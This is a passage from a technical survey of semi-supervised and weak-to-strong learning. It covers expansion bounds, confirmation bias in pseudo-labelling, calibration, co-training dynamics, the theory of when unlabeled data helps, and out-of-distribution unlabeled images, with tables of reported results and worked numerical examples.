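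Checking every possible set of reviews would be hopeless, but the theorem only needs expansion for sets that some student could produce. If the students are simple enough, a large sample gives a reliable estimate of the expansion of all such sets at once. Finding the set that expands least is still hard, so the researchers used a shortcut. They trained five students on different parts of the data and took the lowest expansion they found:

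| Reviews | Rule's error | Expansion | Calculated bound | Highest student error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.11 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Positive | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.35 |

The calculation correctly predicted an improvement on negative reviews but gave no reason to expect one on positive reviews. Wei and colleagues' theorem, adapted to this setting, doesn't apply to the positive reviews because it requires an expansion of at least 0.49 from mislabeled to correctly labeled reviews, and the measured value was 0.32.

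The agreement between bounds and results is encouraging, but it comes from one rule and one dataset. The five students may not include the worst case, and the calculation excluded reviews on which the student wasn't robust, so the figures aren't strict guarantees. The method also needs true labels to determine which of the rule's labels are wrong, so a researcher can use it to explain why a student improved, but not to decide whether to trust a student when there are no reliable labels.

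### Correcting systematic errors

A student can correct a systematic error if enough correctly labeled inputs resemble the mislabeled ones. In the ten-group example, suppose augmentation connects one mislabeled group to three correctly labeled groups of the same class. A student that must give all four groups the same answer will learn the correct one, because it fits 300 labels instead of 100. If the two mislabeled groups connect only to each other, the student still copies both mistakes.

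*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (Shin, Cooper and Sala, 2024) builds on Lang and colleagues' theorem to describe which inputs provide such connections. It distinguishes easy patterns, which the weak labeler can use, from hard patterns, which only the student can learn. A film review might contain the word "incredible", an easy pattern, and a subtler sign of approval, a hard one. The labeler gets the review right because of the word, and the student can use that label to learn the subtler sign. The student can then classify reviews that contain only the subtler sign, on which the labeler is unreliable.

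The number of inputs that contain both patterns therefore matters more than the total. If 300 out of 10,000 machine-labeled reviews contain both, the student has only about 300 useful examples of the hard pattern. In a simulation by Shin and colleagues, a student trained with very few such inputs did poorly on the hard pattern and could even become worse at the easy one. As the number of these inputs grew, the student's accuracy approached that of a student trained on true labels.

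They also propose an algorithm for finding these inputs without true labels. It assumes that the labeler has low confidence when an input contains only hard patterns, then looks for similar inputs on which the labeler is confident. This could fail if the labeler is confidently wrong. For instance, a classifier that has learned to treat "schedule" as a sign of a course page may be very confident about the seminar pages it mislabels.

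A student is more likely to correct its teacher's mistakes if it relies on different features. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) analyzes teachers misled by a feature that often accompanies the correct answer but doesn't determine it. It proves that, under certain conditions, a student can handle the misleading feature better than its teacher, and that the gain is larger the less similar the two models are.

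## When does self-training reinforce its own errors?

In self-training, the teacher is the student itself or an earlier version of it, so the two rely on much the same features. A network that trains on its own wrong pseudo-labels therefore tends to grow more confident in them. This problem is called confirmation bias, and Tarvainen and Valpola hoped to reduce it with a separate teacher.

Suppose a network gives an unlabeled photograph of a dog a 0.6 probability of showing a cat, and "cat" becomes the pseudo-label. With gradient steps of size 1 on the log-odds, three updates raise the probability of "cat" to 0.69, 0.75 and then 0.80. Each new prediction produces the same pseudo-label, and the photograph has no true label to correct the error.

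Training on a wrong pseudo-label also affects predictions for other images. *Learning Dynamics of Logits Debiasing for Long-Tailed Semi-Supervised Learning* shows that an update's effect on another image depends on how similarly the network processes the two images and on the gap between the prediction and its target. In a small experiment with MNIST digits, repeated training on a wrong pseudo-label gradually lowered the predicted probability of "4" for a different image that did show a 4.

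### Two remedies and why they work

Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, measured how much damage this does. Their network trained on soft pseudo-labels and replaced them with its latest predictions after every pass through the data. They then tested two remedies, alone and together. The table shows error rates on held-out CIFAR-10 images:

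| Training | 500 labels | 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-labels only | 52.44% | 11.40% |
| At least 16 labeled images per batch | 35.08% | 10.90% |
| Mixup | 32.10% | 7.16% |
| Both | 13.68% | 6.90% |

Mixup, which MixMatch also uses, blends random pairs of images and their targets. If a dog image with the pseudo-label "cat" makes up half of a blend with a truck image, the target is half cat and half truck. The network can't fit this target by giving "cat" a probability near 1, so the wrong label raises its confidence in "cat" less. The other image and the proportions change each time, which probably makes the wrong label harder to memorize.

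The minimum number of labeled images per batch matters because true labels are the only part of training that can contradict a wrong prediction. With 500 labels among 45,000 training images, a random batch of 100 has about one labeled image. Raising this to 16 gives the true labels far more influence. With 4,000 labels, a batch already has about nine, which explains why the change helped so little there. But setting the minimum too high, at 64 with 500 labels and mixup, raised the error rate from 13.68% to 19.40%.

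Adding dropout and random color changes gave test error rates of 8.80% with 500 labels and 5.97% with 4,000, compared with 27.45% and 11.41% for Mean Teacher with the same type of network. Arazo and colleagues reported the best pass of each run, so their error rates are somewhat low. How well the remedies worked also depended on the network. With 250 labels, the error rate with a different network was 24.81%, more than twice that of MixMatch.

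### Why accuracy can rise and then fall

Wrong labels can do little harm at first and then spread quickly. Balcan and colleagues describe this with a pair of equations for co-training, in which confident labels spread between similar examples. Let c be the share of course pages that at least one classifier confidently accepts as course pages, and let o be the share of other pages that it wrongly accepts. In each round,

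rise in c = εc(1 − c) + η × rise in o

rise in o = εo(1 − o) + η × rise in c

and neither share can exceed 1. The number ε sets how fast labels spread, and the noise rate η is the fraction of new connections that lead to a page of the wrong class. Growth is slow when few pages have been accepted, because there are few to spread from, and slow again when few remain.

Each rise depends on the other, so the two equations have to be solved together. Writing A for εc(1 − c) and B for εo(1 − o) gives

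rise in c = (A + ηB) / (1 − η²)

rise in o = (B + ηA) / (1 − η²)

Suppose that ε is 1, half of all pages are course pages, and the classifiers start by accepting 10% of the course pages and no others. With η = 0.1, A is 0.09 and B is 0, so c rises by 0.091 and o by 0.009 in the first round. Further rounds give:

| Round | c, η = 0.1 | o, η = 0.1 | Accuracy | c, η = 0.01 | o, η = 0.01 | Accuracy |
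|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0% | 55% | 10% | 0% | 55% |
| 2 | 35% | 3% | 66% | 34% | 0.3% | 67% |
| 4 | 83% | 20% | 82% | 81% | 2% | 90% |
| 5 | 99% | 37% | 81% | 97% | 4% | 96% |
| 6 | 100% | 60% | 70% | 100% | 8% | 96% |
| 8 | 100% | 98% | 51% | 100% | 29% | 86% |

Accuracy here counts every page that neither classifier accepts as "not a course page". Subtracting one rise from the other shows where it peaks:

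rise in c − rise in o = ε(c − o)(1 − c − o) / (1 + η)

This is positive while c + o is below 1 and negative afterward. By then the classifiers have accepted most of the course pages, so they can add few more correct labels, but the number of wrong labels is still growing fast.

Reducing the noise raises peak accuracy but only delays the decline. While o is small, it roughly doubles every round, so cutting the noise by a factor of ten delays the decline by only three or four rounds. With η = 0.001, accuracy peaks at 99.5% in round 6 and falls to 56% by round 14.

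Balcan and colleagues compared these predictions with simulations at noise rates of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. Each view had 5,000 clusters per class, and each cluster in one view was connected to three in the other. At all three noise rates, accuracy rose until c + o reached about 1 and then fell. But the equations are a heuristic and assume that the classifiers never withdraw a label and that labels spread equally fast in both classes.

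When the classes are equally common, c + o = 1 means that the classifiers have accepted half of all pages, which is the true share of course pages. In this model, a learner given this share could stop at the peak without any new labels.

### Some classes collect too many pseudo-labels

Image classifiers can also use known class proportions, because confirmation bias often favors some classes over others. In *Debiased Learning from Naturally Imbalanced Pseudo-Labels*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained FixMatch on CIFAR-10 with four labels per class. The classes were equally common, but the pseudo-labels were heavily imbalanced throughout training. Many ships, for example, were labeled "plane". Training on those images makes the network more likely to predict "plane" for other ships, which then receive that label in the next round of pseudo-labeling.

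Similarity between classes explains much of this imbalance. Wang, Wu and colleagues also examined CLIP, a pretrained model that matches images with text, on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. It assigned more than 3,500 images to one class, about three times as many as the class contains. The classes it predicted least often tended to closely resemble other classes. Raising the confidence threshold could make the imbalance worse.

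If some classes are rarer in the training data, the network also learns to favor the common ones. *Learning Dynamics* measures this preference by giving the network a solid-color image, which contains no evidence for any class. On an imbalanced version of CIFAR-10, the network's predicted probabilities for this image came to match the class proportions in the training set.

Distribution alignment corrects predictions whose average doesn't match the expected class proportions:

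aligned probability ∝ probability × expected share of the class / average prediction for the class

Suppose ships and planes are equally common, but the network's average prediction is 0.6 for "plane" and 0.4 for "ship". If it gives a photograph 0.55 for "plane" and 0.45 for "ship", alignment changes these to 0.45 and 0.55. This helps only if the expected shares are right. If 60% of the images were planes, alignment would create errors. It also can't correct for errors that cancel out, such as equal numbers of ships labeled as planes and planes labeled as ships.

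FlexMatch and FreeMatch instead lower the confidence threshold for neglected classes, which lets in more of their examples but also more mistakes.

*Keep It on a Leash* (Hou, Han and colleagues, 2025) addresses data in which some classes are rare and the class proportions of the unlabeled images are unknown. Its method accepts a pseudo-label only if the weakly and strongly altered versions of an image both pass the threshold and get the same class. It adds these images to the labeled set and counts the images in each class of the enlarged set. During training, it adds the logarithm of each class's share to that class's score before calculating the loss. This term favors the common classes, so the network doesn't have to learn to favor them, and the method drops the term when making predictions.

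In one test on CIFAR-10, the labeled set had 400 images of the most common class and four of the rarest, and the unlabeled set had a different class mix. The method reached 82.1% accuracy, compared with 62.2% for FixMatch and 65.4% for FreeMatch. When both sets had the same class mix, its lead over the best earlier method was about 4 percentage points. The class counts still include any wrong pseudo-labels that pass the filter, which can easily happen when a network consistently mistakes ships for planes.

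### What a confidence threshold misses

A high confidence threshold keeps out many wrong pseudo-labels but also discards correct ones. *SoftMatch* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the trade-off with points arranged in two crescents, only four of them labeled. FixMatch's fixed threshold excluded about 71% of the correct pseudo-labels. FlexMatch used more of them, but about 16% of the pseudo-labels it used were wrong. SoftMatch gives less confident predictions a smaller weight instead of discarding them.

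Many of the discarded images lie near the boundary between classes, where the network has the most to learn. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rescuing Discarded Boundary Samples in Semi-Supervised Learning*, trained a second network to correct these images' pseudo-labels and choose which images to return to training. This lowered the average error rate in all 30 combinations of method and dataset tested, by 1.49 percentage points on average. Returning the images with their original pseudo-labels was worse than leaving them out. But the second network learns partly from the main network's confident predictions, so it can also learn that network's confident mistakes.

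A confidence threshold filters out wrong pseudo-labels only as well as the classifier's confidence predicts its accuracy. A classifier is well calibrated if, for example, 90% of its predictions with a confidence of 0.9 are right. Mishra, Murugesan and colleagues (2024) found in *Do not trust what you trust* that three pseudo-label methods were more accurate on CIFAR-100 than a network trained on the labeled data alone, but worse calibrated.

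Mishra and colleagues trace this to the loss. After an early period, the network assigned the same class to the weakly and strongly altered versions of more than 80% of the unlabeled images used in training. The loss on such an image is minus the logarithm of the highest class probability for the strongly altered version. As with entropy minimization, the network can always lower this loss by becoming more confident, whether or not the class is correct. They added a penalty on large gaps between class scores, which improved calibration and usually accuracy.

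Calibration can also differ between classes. *Better (pseudo-)labels for semi-supervised instance segmentation* (2024) measures it separately for each class by averaging accuracy minus confidence. If predictions of "plane" have an average confidence of 0.95 and 80% of them are right, the result is −0.15. The calculation requires true labels, so unlabeled data alone isn't enough to compute the correction.

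### What a few well-chosen labels buy

New labels can contradict mistakes that the network would otherwise repeat, and it matters which images receive them. Gilhuber, Hvingelby and colleagues (2023), in *How To Overcome Confirmation Bias in Semi-Supervised Image Classification By Active Learning*, altered MNIST in three ways. In one version, half of the digits were rare. In another, most images were ambiguous. The last consisted mostly of near-copies, with few examples of unusual handwriting. They started with 20 random labels and added more until there were 250. The table shows accuracy on the normal MNIST test set:

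| Training images | Labels only, random | FixMatch, random | FixMatch, most uncertain | FixMatch, widest coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare digits | 68.9% | 69.0% | 90.1% | 90.3% |
| Ambiguous digits | 82.3% | 71.3% | 62.1% | 78.2% |
| Near-copies | 67.8% | 85.1% | 87.6% | 92.9% |

"Widest coverage" means repeatedly choosing the image whose network features are furthest from those of the images already labeled. With rare digits, this raised FixMatch's accuracy by 21 percentage points for the same number of labels. With ambiguous digits, more than 40% of the pseudo-labels above the threshold were wrong until there were over 200 labels, and FixMatch did worse than training on the labels alone. Requesting labels for the most uncertain images made the results worse, since many of those images had no clear correct label.

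FixMatch's pseudo-labels were more accurate on the near-copies than on ordinary MNIST, but its test accuracy was lower. Training on these pseudo-labels reinforced what the network had already learned about common handwriting and taught it little about the rest.

Wide coverage is a poor strategy when there are only a few labels. *Training from a Better Start Point* (Wen, Pizarro and Williams, 2022) tested the same selection rule on CIFAR-10. With 40 labels, the rule gave 86.2% accuracy, against 82.8% for random labels, but with ten labels it gave 31.9%, against 58.2%, because the ten images it chose missed too many of the classes. Wen and colleagues instead grouped the images by features learned without labels and chose images near the centers of the groups. With ten labels, this choice of images raised accuracy from 58.17% to 76.65% without the other parts of their method.

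They then spread those ten labels through the groups and used the results as extra pseudo-labels early in training, which raised accuracy to 82.95%. In a smaller experiment with two crescents, extra pseudo-labels helped most at the start, before the network had fitted many wrong ones. All these averages come from only three runs, and accuracy with random labels varied by about 13 percentage points.

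### Why only true labels reveal the problem

Suppose a network assigns a probability of 0.99 to the pseudo-label of each of 1,000 images. Its average loss on them is 0.01 and its average confidence is 0.99, whether all the pseudo-labels are right or 200 are wrong. Both numbers measure how closely the network's predictions match its own pseudo-labels. In the co-training example with η = 0.01, the number of confidently accepted pages keeps rising from round 6 to round 8 while accuracy falls from 96% to 86%.

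A labeled test set kept out of training measures accuracy directly. If 20% of the network's predictions are wrong, a random test set of 100 images will usually give an estimated error rate between 12% and 28%. That is precise enough to expose a serious failure but not to compare two similar methods. Accuracy on the labeled training images is a poor substitute because the network may have memorized them.

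A random test set can still miss a rare class. If a class makes up 1% of the data, 100 random images have a 37% chance of including none of it, which would hide even a total failure on that class. *Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (2025) therefore uses a held-out set with the same number of images from each class and tracks the lowest accuracy on any class. With ten test images per class, a network that labels every cat as a dog would get none of the ten cats right. A test set of this size for CIFAR-10 takes 100 labels, more than twice the 40 that FixMatch needed for training.

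## When does unlabeled data help, and when does it hurt?

A labeled test set can show whether unlabeled examples made a classifier worse, but only after training. Theorists have tried to work out in advance how many labels unlabeled examples can save. Their answers range from almost all of the labels to none, mostly because the theorists assume different relationships between the distribution of inputs, p(x), and the labels.

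### When only the class names are missing

Castelli and Cover (1995) give one of the most favorable results for unlabeled data. They assume that each example's class is chosen at random and its input is then drawn from that class's distribution, so the unlabeled inputs follow a mixture of two distributions. They also assume that the mixture is identifiable, meaning that only one pair of distributions could have produced it. With unlimited unlabeled data, a learner can recover both distributions and needs labels only to match them to the classes.

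A few labels are enough for that. The learner's excess error is the amount by which its error rate exceeds the lowest possible one. According to Mey and Loog, it is at most about Bⁿ, where n is the number of labels and

B = 2√(η(1 − η)) × ∫ √(f₁(x) f₂(x)) dx

Here η is the share of examples in the first class, and f₁ and f₂ are the densities of the two distributions. If the classes are equally common and form bell curves whose means are two standard deviations apart, B is 0.61. Each extra label then cuts the bound by 39%, and ten labels bring it below 1%. Ordinary bounds shrink in proportion to 1/√n, so halving them takes four times as many labels. The lowest possible error rate is still 16% in this example, because the curves overlap.

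With finite data, the learner can only estimate the distributions. Rigollet (2007) proved a similar result for clusters estimated from a sample, but the number of unlabeled examples has to grow exponentially with the number of labels to maintain this rate. Balcan and Blum, in *A Discriminative Model for Semi-Supervised Learning*, also object that such assumptions leave only one natural way to divide the data, whereas a collection of documents usually has several.

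### When the model is wrong

A learner that fits distributions has to assume a form for them, such as bell curves. If the form is right, labeled and unlabeled examples both provide information about the same parameters, and with enough data the unlabeled ones can't hurt. If the form is wrong, adding unlabeled examples can raise the error rate (Cozman and Cohen, 2006). The parameters that best describe the inputs alone may then differ from those that best describe inputs and labels together, and unlabeled examples move the estimate toward the parameters that describe the inputs alone.

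Suppose that web pages form three tight groups along a line. Half of all pages are at 0 and belong to class A. The other half belong to class B, with 40% of all pages at 4 and 10% at 12. The model gives each class one bell curve and makes both curves equally wide, which describes class B poorly. With enough labels and no unlabeled pages, it centers the curves at 0 and 5.6, puts the boundary at 2.8 and classifies every page correctly. If unlabeled pages dominate training, the model fits the data better with one curve over the groups at 0 and 4 and another over the group at 12. It then mislabels every page at 4, a 40% error rate.

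More unlabeled pages would only reinforce this fit. Giving them less weight limits the damage, as Nigam and colleagues found in their own experiments with web pages.

### Causes and effects

Schölkopf and colleagues (2012) base their argument about the direction of causation on the assumption that the distribution of a cause is independent of the mechanism that turns the cause into an effect, so learning about one gives no information about the other.

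If the label causes the input, then

p(x) = Σ p(y) p(x|y)

summed over the classes. The same two factors determine p(y|x), so samples from p(x) can help a learner estimate it. Suppose an infection raises body temperature from about 37 °C to about 39 °C. A large set of unlabeled readings has two peaks, and a learner can guess that the boundary is near 38 °C before it sees any diagnosis. By contrast, a survey of smoking habits shows how common heavy smoking is, but not how much it raises the risk of lung disease.

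The causal direction isn't always clear. When someone means to write a 7, the intended digit causes the image, but an annotator who labels a photograph is responding to the image. Inputs can also include both causes and effects, and a method by von Kügelgen and colleagues (2019) handles this case by using unlabeled data only for the effects. The independence assumption may also fail. For example, if people who know they are at high risk smoke less, the risk affects the distribution of smoking.

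When the inputs cause the label, a learner can still use p(x) to reweight its labeled examples. If heavy smokers make up 30% of the labeled patients but 10% of the population, the learner can give each of them a weight of one third. Sokolovska and colleagues (2008) proved that, in the limit of many labeled examples, this kind of reweighting improves on ordinary training only if the model can't represent the true relationship exactly.

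### The worst case

Ben-David, Lu and Pál, in *Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help?* (2008), asked how many fewer labels a learner needs when it knows p(x) completely but knows only which family of rules contains the correct one. One of their cases is a cutoff on a line. Suppose that every page above a certain length is a course page and every shorter page is not. The labeled pages then place the cutoff between the longest non-course page and the shortest course page among them.

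Suppose 10% of all pages fall in this gap. Labels alone don't show where in the gap these pages lie, so in the worst case a learner's cutoff could misclassify nearly all of them. A learner that is also given p(x) can place its cutoff so that half of them fall on each side, which limits its error to 5% of all pages. Doubling the number of labels roughly halves the gap, so knowing p(x) reduces the worst-case error about as much as doubling the labels would.

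Ben-David and colleagues proved that, for cutoffs under smooth distributions, unlabeled data reduces the number of labels needed by at most a constant factor, and conjectured that the same holds for every family of rules. The conjecture concerns the hardest rule in the family for each distribution, so the reduction could still be much larger for a rule that follows the clusters.

Later results depend on the family's VC dimension, the largest number of inputs to which its rules can give every possible combination of labels. For cutoffs this is 1. *Unlabeled Data Does Provably Help* (Darnstädt, Simon and Szörényi, 2013) showed that the conjecture nearly holds when the correct rule is in the family and the VC dimension is finite, but can fail when the VC dimension is infinite. *The information-theoretic value of unlabeled data in semi-supervised learning* (Golovnev and colleagues, 2019) found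 families for which the constant grows in proportion to the VC dimension, so a "constant factor" can be a large saving. When any labeling of a finite set of inputs is possible, the labels seen so far give no information about the remaining inputs. The same paper proved that in this case, knowing p(x) saves no labels compared with a learner that doesn't know p(x) but is allowed to be wrong twice as often.

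An example from Niyogi (2013) shows that unlabeled data can save an unlimited number of labels. All the inputs lie on a closed loop of unknown shape, with one half of the loop in each class. Unlabeled points reveal the loop's shape, so the learner needs labels only to find the two places where the class changes. Without unlabeled points, no fixed number of labels is enough for every possible loop. *Relatively Smart II* (2026) raises the possibility that saving labels also requires a much more complicated learning procedure.

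Relying on clusters can lead to errors even when each class forms a single cluster, as Ben-David and colleagues also showed. Suppose two equally common classes follow normal distributions, one centered at 0 with a standard deviation of 1 and the other at 5 with a standard deviation of 3. The data are sparsest between the two centers at about 2.75, but the best cutoff is at about 1.8. Placing the cutoff at the sparsest point, as the low-density assumption suggests, would raise the error rate from about 9% to 11.5%.

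### How far apart the clusters are

Singh, Nowak and Zhu (2008), in *Unlabeled data*, explain why unlabeled data seem to help in some studies and not in others. An analysis that assumes unlimited labels can miss the benefit, because enough labels eventually make the unlabeled data superfluous. They therefore ask what a learner can do with a given number of labels.

When k points are spread over a unit square, neighboring points are typically about 1/√k apart, and a learner can detect a gap between clusters only if it is wider than this spacing. The spacing is 0.1 for 100 labeled points and 0.01 for 10,000 unlabeled ones. Leaving aside constants, the learner can find a gap of 0.3 from the labeled points alone and can't find a gap of 0.003 even with the unlabeled points. Unlabeled data help with gaps in between, such as 0.03. In ten dimensions the two spacings are 0.63 and 0.40, which differ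 by a factor of about 1.6 instead of 10, so unlabeled data help with a much narrower relative range of gaps.

Within that range, the benefit can be large. In one four-dimensional case where labels vary smoothly within each cluster, halving the error bound takes four times as many labels with unlabeled data and 16 times as many without it.

### Compatibility and the number of labels

Balcan and Blum formalize the framework from Blum's slides. The user chooses a compatibility function χ(h, x) that scores from 0 to 1 how well a rule h fits the user's belief at an input x. If the belief is that boundaries avoid dense regions, χ could be 0 when x is close to h's boundary and 1 otherwise. A rule's unlabeled error rate is 1 minus its average compatibility, which the learner can estimate without labels.

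Suppose the correct rule belongs to a finite family and is fully compatible. To find a rule with an error rate of at most ε, with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to have

labels = (1/ε) × [ln N + ln(2/δ)]

where N is the number of rules whose unlabeled error rate is at most ε. In words, the learner needs enough labels to choose among the rules that fit the belief, instead of among all the rules in the family. The same formula, with N as the size of the whole family, gives the number of unlabeled examples.

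With a million rules, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, about 175 unlabeled pages are enough to check compatibility. If 100 rules remain, the learner needs 83 labels, compared with about 168 under the standard bound for labels alone. Eliminating 99.99% of the rules saves only about half the labels because the number needed depends on the logarithm of the number of rules. If the pages form no clusters, every rule may be equally compatible, in which case the learner saves no labels.

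A wrong belief can increase the number of labels needed, but Balcan and Blum show how to limit the increase. Suppose the learner tries rules in order of compatibility until one fits the labels. If the belief is wrong, the correct rule might be 500,000th in that order but 100th in a list made without unlabeled data. By alternating between the two lists, the learner reaches it by 200th place at the latest. Doubling the rank from 100 to 200 adds ln 2 to the logarithm in the label bound, which means about seven extra labels when ε is 0.1.

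### Better baselines

In experiments, the apparent value of unlabeled data also depends on how good the labels-only baseline is. Oliver, Odena and colleagues (2018), in *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms*, compared several methods using the same network and 1,000 tuning trials each. They gave the labels-only baseline just as many. The table shows error rates on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels:

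| Training | Error |
|---|---|
| Labels only | 20.26% |
| Pseudo-labels | 17.78% |
| Π-model | 16.37% |
| Mean Teacher | 15.87% |
| Virtual adversarial training | 13.86% |
| The same with entropy minimization | 13.13% |
| Labels only, larger network | 13.4% |
| Labels only, pretrained on ImageNet | 12.09% |

Every method helped, but by less than earlier papers had reported. Laine and Aila had reported that their Π-model improved on its baseline by more than 22 percentage points. Here the gain was about 4 points, mostly because the new baseline was much better. A larger, heavily regularized network trained without unlabeled images came close to the best semi-supervised result.

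Pretraining on ImageNet did even better. Removing the 252 ImageNet classes that resembled CIFAR-10 classes raised the error rate only to 12.91%. But ImageNet is itself a large labeled dataset, and pretraining on it gave no convincing results on SVHN house numbers. Oliver and colleagues recommend semi-supervised learning mainly where no similar labeled dataset exists.

Oliver and colleagues also warn about the labels researchers use for tuning. Researchers often trained SVHN models on 1,000 labels but tuned them on about 7,000 more. A standard inequality shows that estimating an error rate to within 1 percentage point, with 95% confidence, can take more than 18,000 labeled examples. Fewer are enough if errors are rare, but an error rate of 15% still requires about 4,900. When they used validation sets a tenth the size of the training set, Oliver and colleagues couldn't tell the methods apart,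 even by comparing them on the same images.

### Pretrained models

Networks pretrained on very large collections are now the usual starting point for image classification. *Revisiting Semi-Supervised Learning in the Era of Foundation Models* (Zhang, Mai and colleagues, 2025) tested whether unlabeled images still help such networks. It used CLIP and DINOv2, which learned from images without class labels. The six datasets ranged from satellite photographs to eye scans, and the networks did poorly on them without further training.

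Retraining the whole network on a few labels per class could match or beat the semi-supervised methods. Zhang, Mai and colleagues then tried LoRA and AdaptFormer, which train small additions to a network and leave most of it unchanged. The table shows average accuracy (%) over 12 combinations of dataset and number of labels. FineSSL is a semi-supervised method for pretrained models.

| Training | CLIP, LoRA | CLIP, AdaptFormer | DINOv2, LoRA | DINOv2, AdaptFormer |
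|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 55.7 | 55.6 | 56.0 | 51.6 |
| FixMatch | 53.7 | 53.7 | 47.6 | 47.7 |
| FlexMatch | 56.2 | 53.9 | 48.6 | 47.8 |
| SoftMatch | 59.7 | 56.3 | 50.2 | 48.5 |
| FineSSL | 53.9 | 51.6 | 49.8 | 46.8 |
| Self-training, one model | 54.7 | 56.7 | 52.9 | 52.5 |
| Self-training, several models | 60.5 | 61.0 | 61.2 | 61.5 |

With DINOv2, all four existing semi-supervised methods did worse on average than training on the labeled data alone, but results varied widely between tasks. On satellite photographs with two labels per class, SoftMatch raised the accuracy of CLIP with LoRA from 72.1% to 83.7%. On judging distances in street scenes with ten labels per class, it lowered the accuracy of DINOv2 with LoRA from 71.7% to 27.9%.

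Tuning may explain some of the losses. Zhang, Mai and colleagues chose settings using seven measures that don't require extra labels, such as how well the network's features form clusters. On average, the chosen settings were 2.6 percentage points less accurate than the best available ones, and the gap was sometimes much larger.

The last row of the table shows the paper's own method. Networks fine-tuned from both CLIP and DINOv2 vote on the label of each unlabeled image, and a new network trains on the share of votes each label receives, with no confidence threshold. Self-training with a single model had little or no benefit, so most of the improvement came from combining models that make different mistakes. But the comparison slightly favors the voting method, because it uses two pretrained networks while the labels-only baseline uses one.

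"Labels only" also has a narrower meaning here than in the older experiments, because DINOv2 had already learned from a huge number of unlabeled images. The results therefore mostly show how little a second round of unlabeled data added.

### Images that belong to no class

Semi-supervised methods usually assume that labeled and unlabeled data come from the same distribution. *Semi-supervised Deep Learning for Image Classification with Distribution Mismatch* (Calderon-Ramirez, Yang and Elizondo, 2022) lists four ways this assumption can fail. The class proportions, the inputs (as with patients from another hospital) or the labeling standards may differ, or the unlabeled data may include classes that the labeled data lack.

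Oliver and colleagues tested what happens when unlabeled data includes classes missing from the labeled data. They used 400 labeled images of each of the six animals in CIFAR-10 and drew the unlabeled images from four classes, gradually replacing animal classes with vehicle classes. A network with only animal classes can't classify a truck correctly, but the methods still train it to make confident or consistent predictions about trucks. With enough vehicles, accuracy could fall below that of a network trained on the labeled images alone. Oliver and colleagues didn't retune the methods for this test, and retuning might have narrowed the gap.

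The test also changed two things at once, because each added vehicle class replaced a class of useful animals. Losing animals could explain a smaller benefit, but not a result worse than using no unlabeled images at all. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *C-Score*, separated the two effects by keeping all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images in the unlabeled set and adding up to 50,000 others. With 40 labels and the maximum number of added images, accuracy in percent was:

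| Added images | FixMatch | FlexMatch | SoftMatch | DS3L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3 | 79.2 | 72.7 | 72.5 |
| CIFAR-100 (other objects and animals) | 62.5 | 64.3 | 60.0 | 61.6 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 70.5 | 69.4 | 68.8 | 70.2 |
| Random noise | 69.0 | 71.0 | 67.2 | 66.8 |

Images that resembled the real classes did the most harm. Accuracy varied by several percentage points between runs, so many of the smaller drops may be due to chance. The experiment has no labels-only baseline, but Sohn and colleagues reached only about 35% accuracy with 40 labels and no unlabeled images, so even the contaminated data were probably much better than none. In the six-animal test, 2,400 labels already gave a good classifier, which left less room for unlabeled images to improve it.

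Chen, Fu and colleagues argue that accuracy can fail to reveal damage. Adding house numbers to the unlabeled data lowered FixMatch's accuracy by less than 1 percentage point, but by their measure it made the predictions almost four times as concentrated on a few classes. However, that measure includes predictions for the house numbers, so a network that classified every house number as a ship would score badly even if it classified real ships and cats correctly.

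### Never doing worse than labels alone

Safe semi-supervised learning aims to guarantee that unlabeled data never make a classifier worse. Li and Zhou (2011) start with a classifier trained only on labeled data and several alternatives whose boundaries run through sparse regions. Their method picks the alternative with the best worst-case improvement over the original, assuming that one of the alternatives is entirely correct.

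Suppose one alternative changes the labels of ten pages, and the other changes the same ten and ten more. Choosing the smaller change corrects ten labels whichever alternative is right. Choosing the larger one corrects 20 if it is right, but otherwise corrects ten and spoils ten. The method therefore makes the smaller change, but this adds ten mistakes if the original labels of those ten pages were correct. The guarantee depends on the low-density assumption and covers only the unlabeled examples used in training.

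Loog (2016) obtained a guarantee without assumptions about the data, but for likelihood instead of accuracy. For certain models that describe both inputs and labels, the method never lowers the probability the model assigns to the training inputs together with their true labels. A classifier with a higher likelihood can still make more mistakes. One that assigns the correct class a probability of 0.55 on each of two pages gets both right, with a likelihood of 0.30. One that assigns 0.99 and 0.49 has a higher likelihood, 0.49, but gets the second page wrong. Krijthe and Loog (2018) proved that, for a large group of classifiers that model only the labels, some labeling of the unlabeled examples always makes a semi-supervised solution do worse than the supervised one.

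Another option is to include labels-only training as one of the settings and choose among them by validation. Azizyan and colleagues (2013) proved that, for one regression method, the extra error from choosing this way shrinks roughly in proportion to (ln n)/n, where n is the number of validation labels. The choice is least reliable when labels are scarce, which is when people most want to use unlabeled data.

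Guo and colleagues (2020) designed DS3L to be safe when unlabeled data include unfamiliar classes. But in the contamination experiment above, it lost about 11 percentage points when Chen, Fu and colleagues added CIFAR-100 images, slightly more than FixMatch did.

*Generalized Distribution-Free Semi-Supervised Learning with Risk Rewrite* (Hirose, Irobe and Kanamori, 2026) avoids assumptions about clusters by using unlabeled data only to estimate the training loss more precisely. Error rates give a simple example. Suppose that 20% of all pages are course pages and a classifier accepts 90% of the labeled course pages, so correctly accepted pages make up 18% of all pages. If the classifier accepts 25% of the unlabeled pages, the other 7% must be mistakes. Another 2% are missed course pages, so the error rate is 9%. This calculation uses no labeled pages from the other class.

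Hirose and colleagues combine such estimates with the ordinary estimate from labeled data and extend the approach to any number of classes. They prove that, with unlimited unlabeled data, the best combination is at least as precise as the labels-only estimate for any fixed classifier. The gain is largest when the classes' shares of the labeled data don't match their true shares. But the true shares must be known, and the unlabeled data must have the same shares. If only 10% of the unlabeled pages were course pages, the classifier in the example would be wrong on 17% of all the unlabeled pages, but the calculation would still give 9%.

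## Can a strong model learn from a weaker supervisor's labels?

When people train a language model by rating its answers, they will sometimes approve wrong ones, even though the model might be able to judge them correctly.

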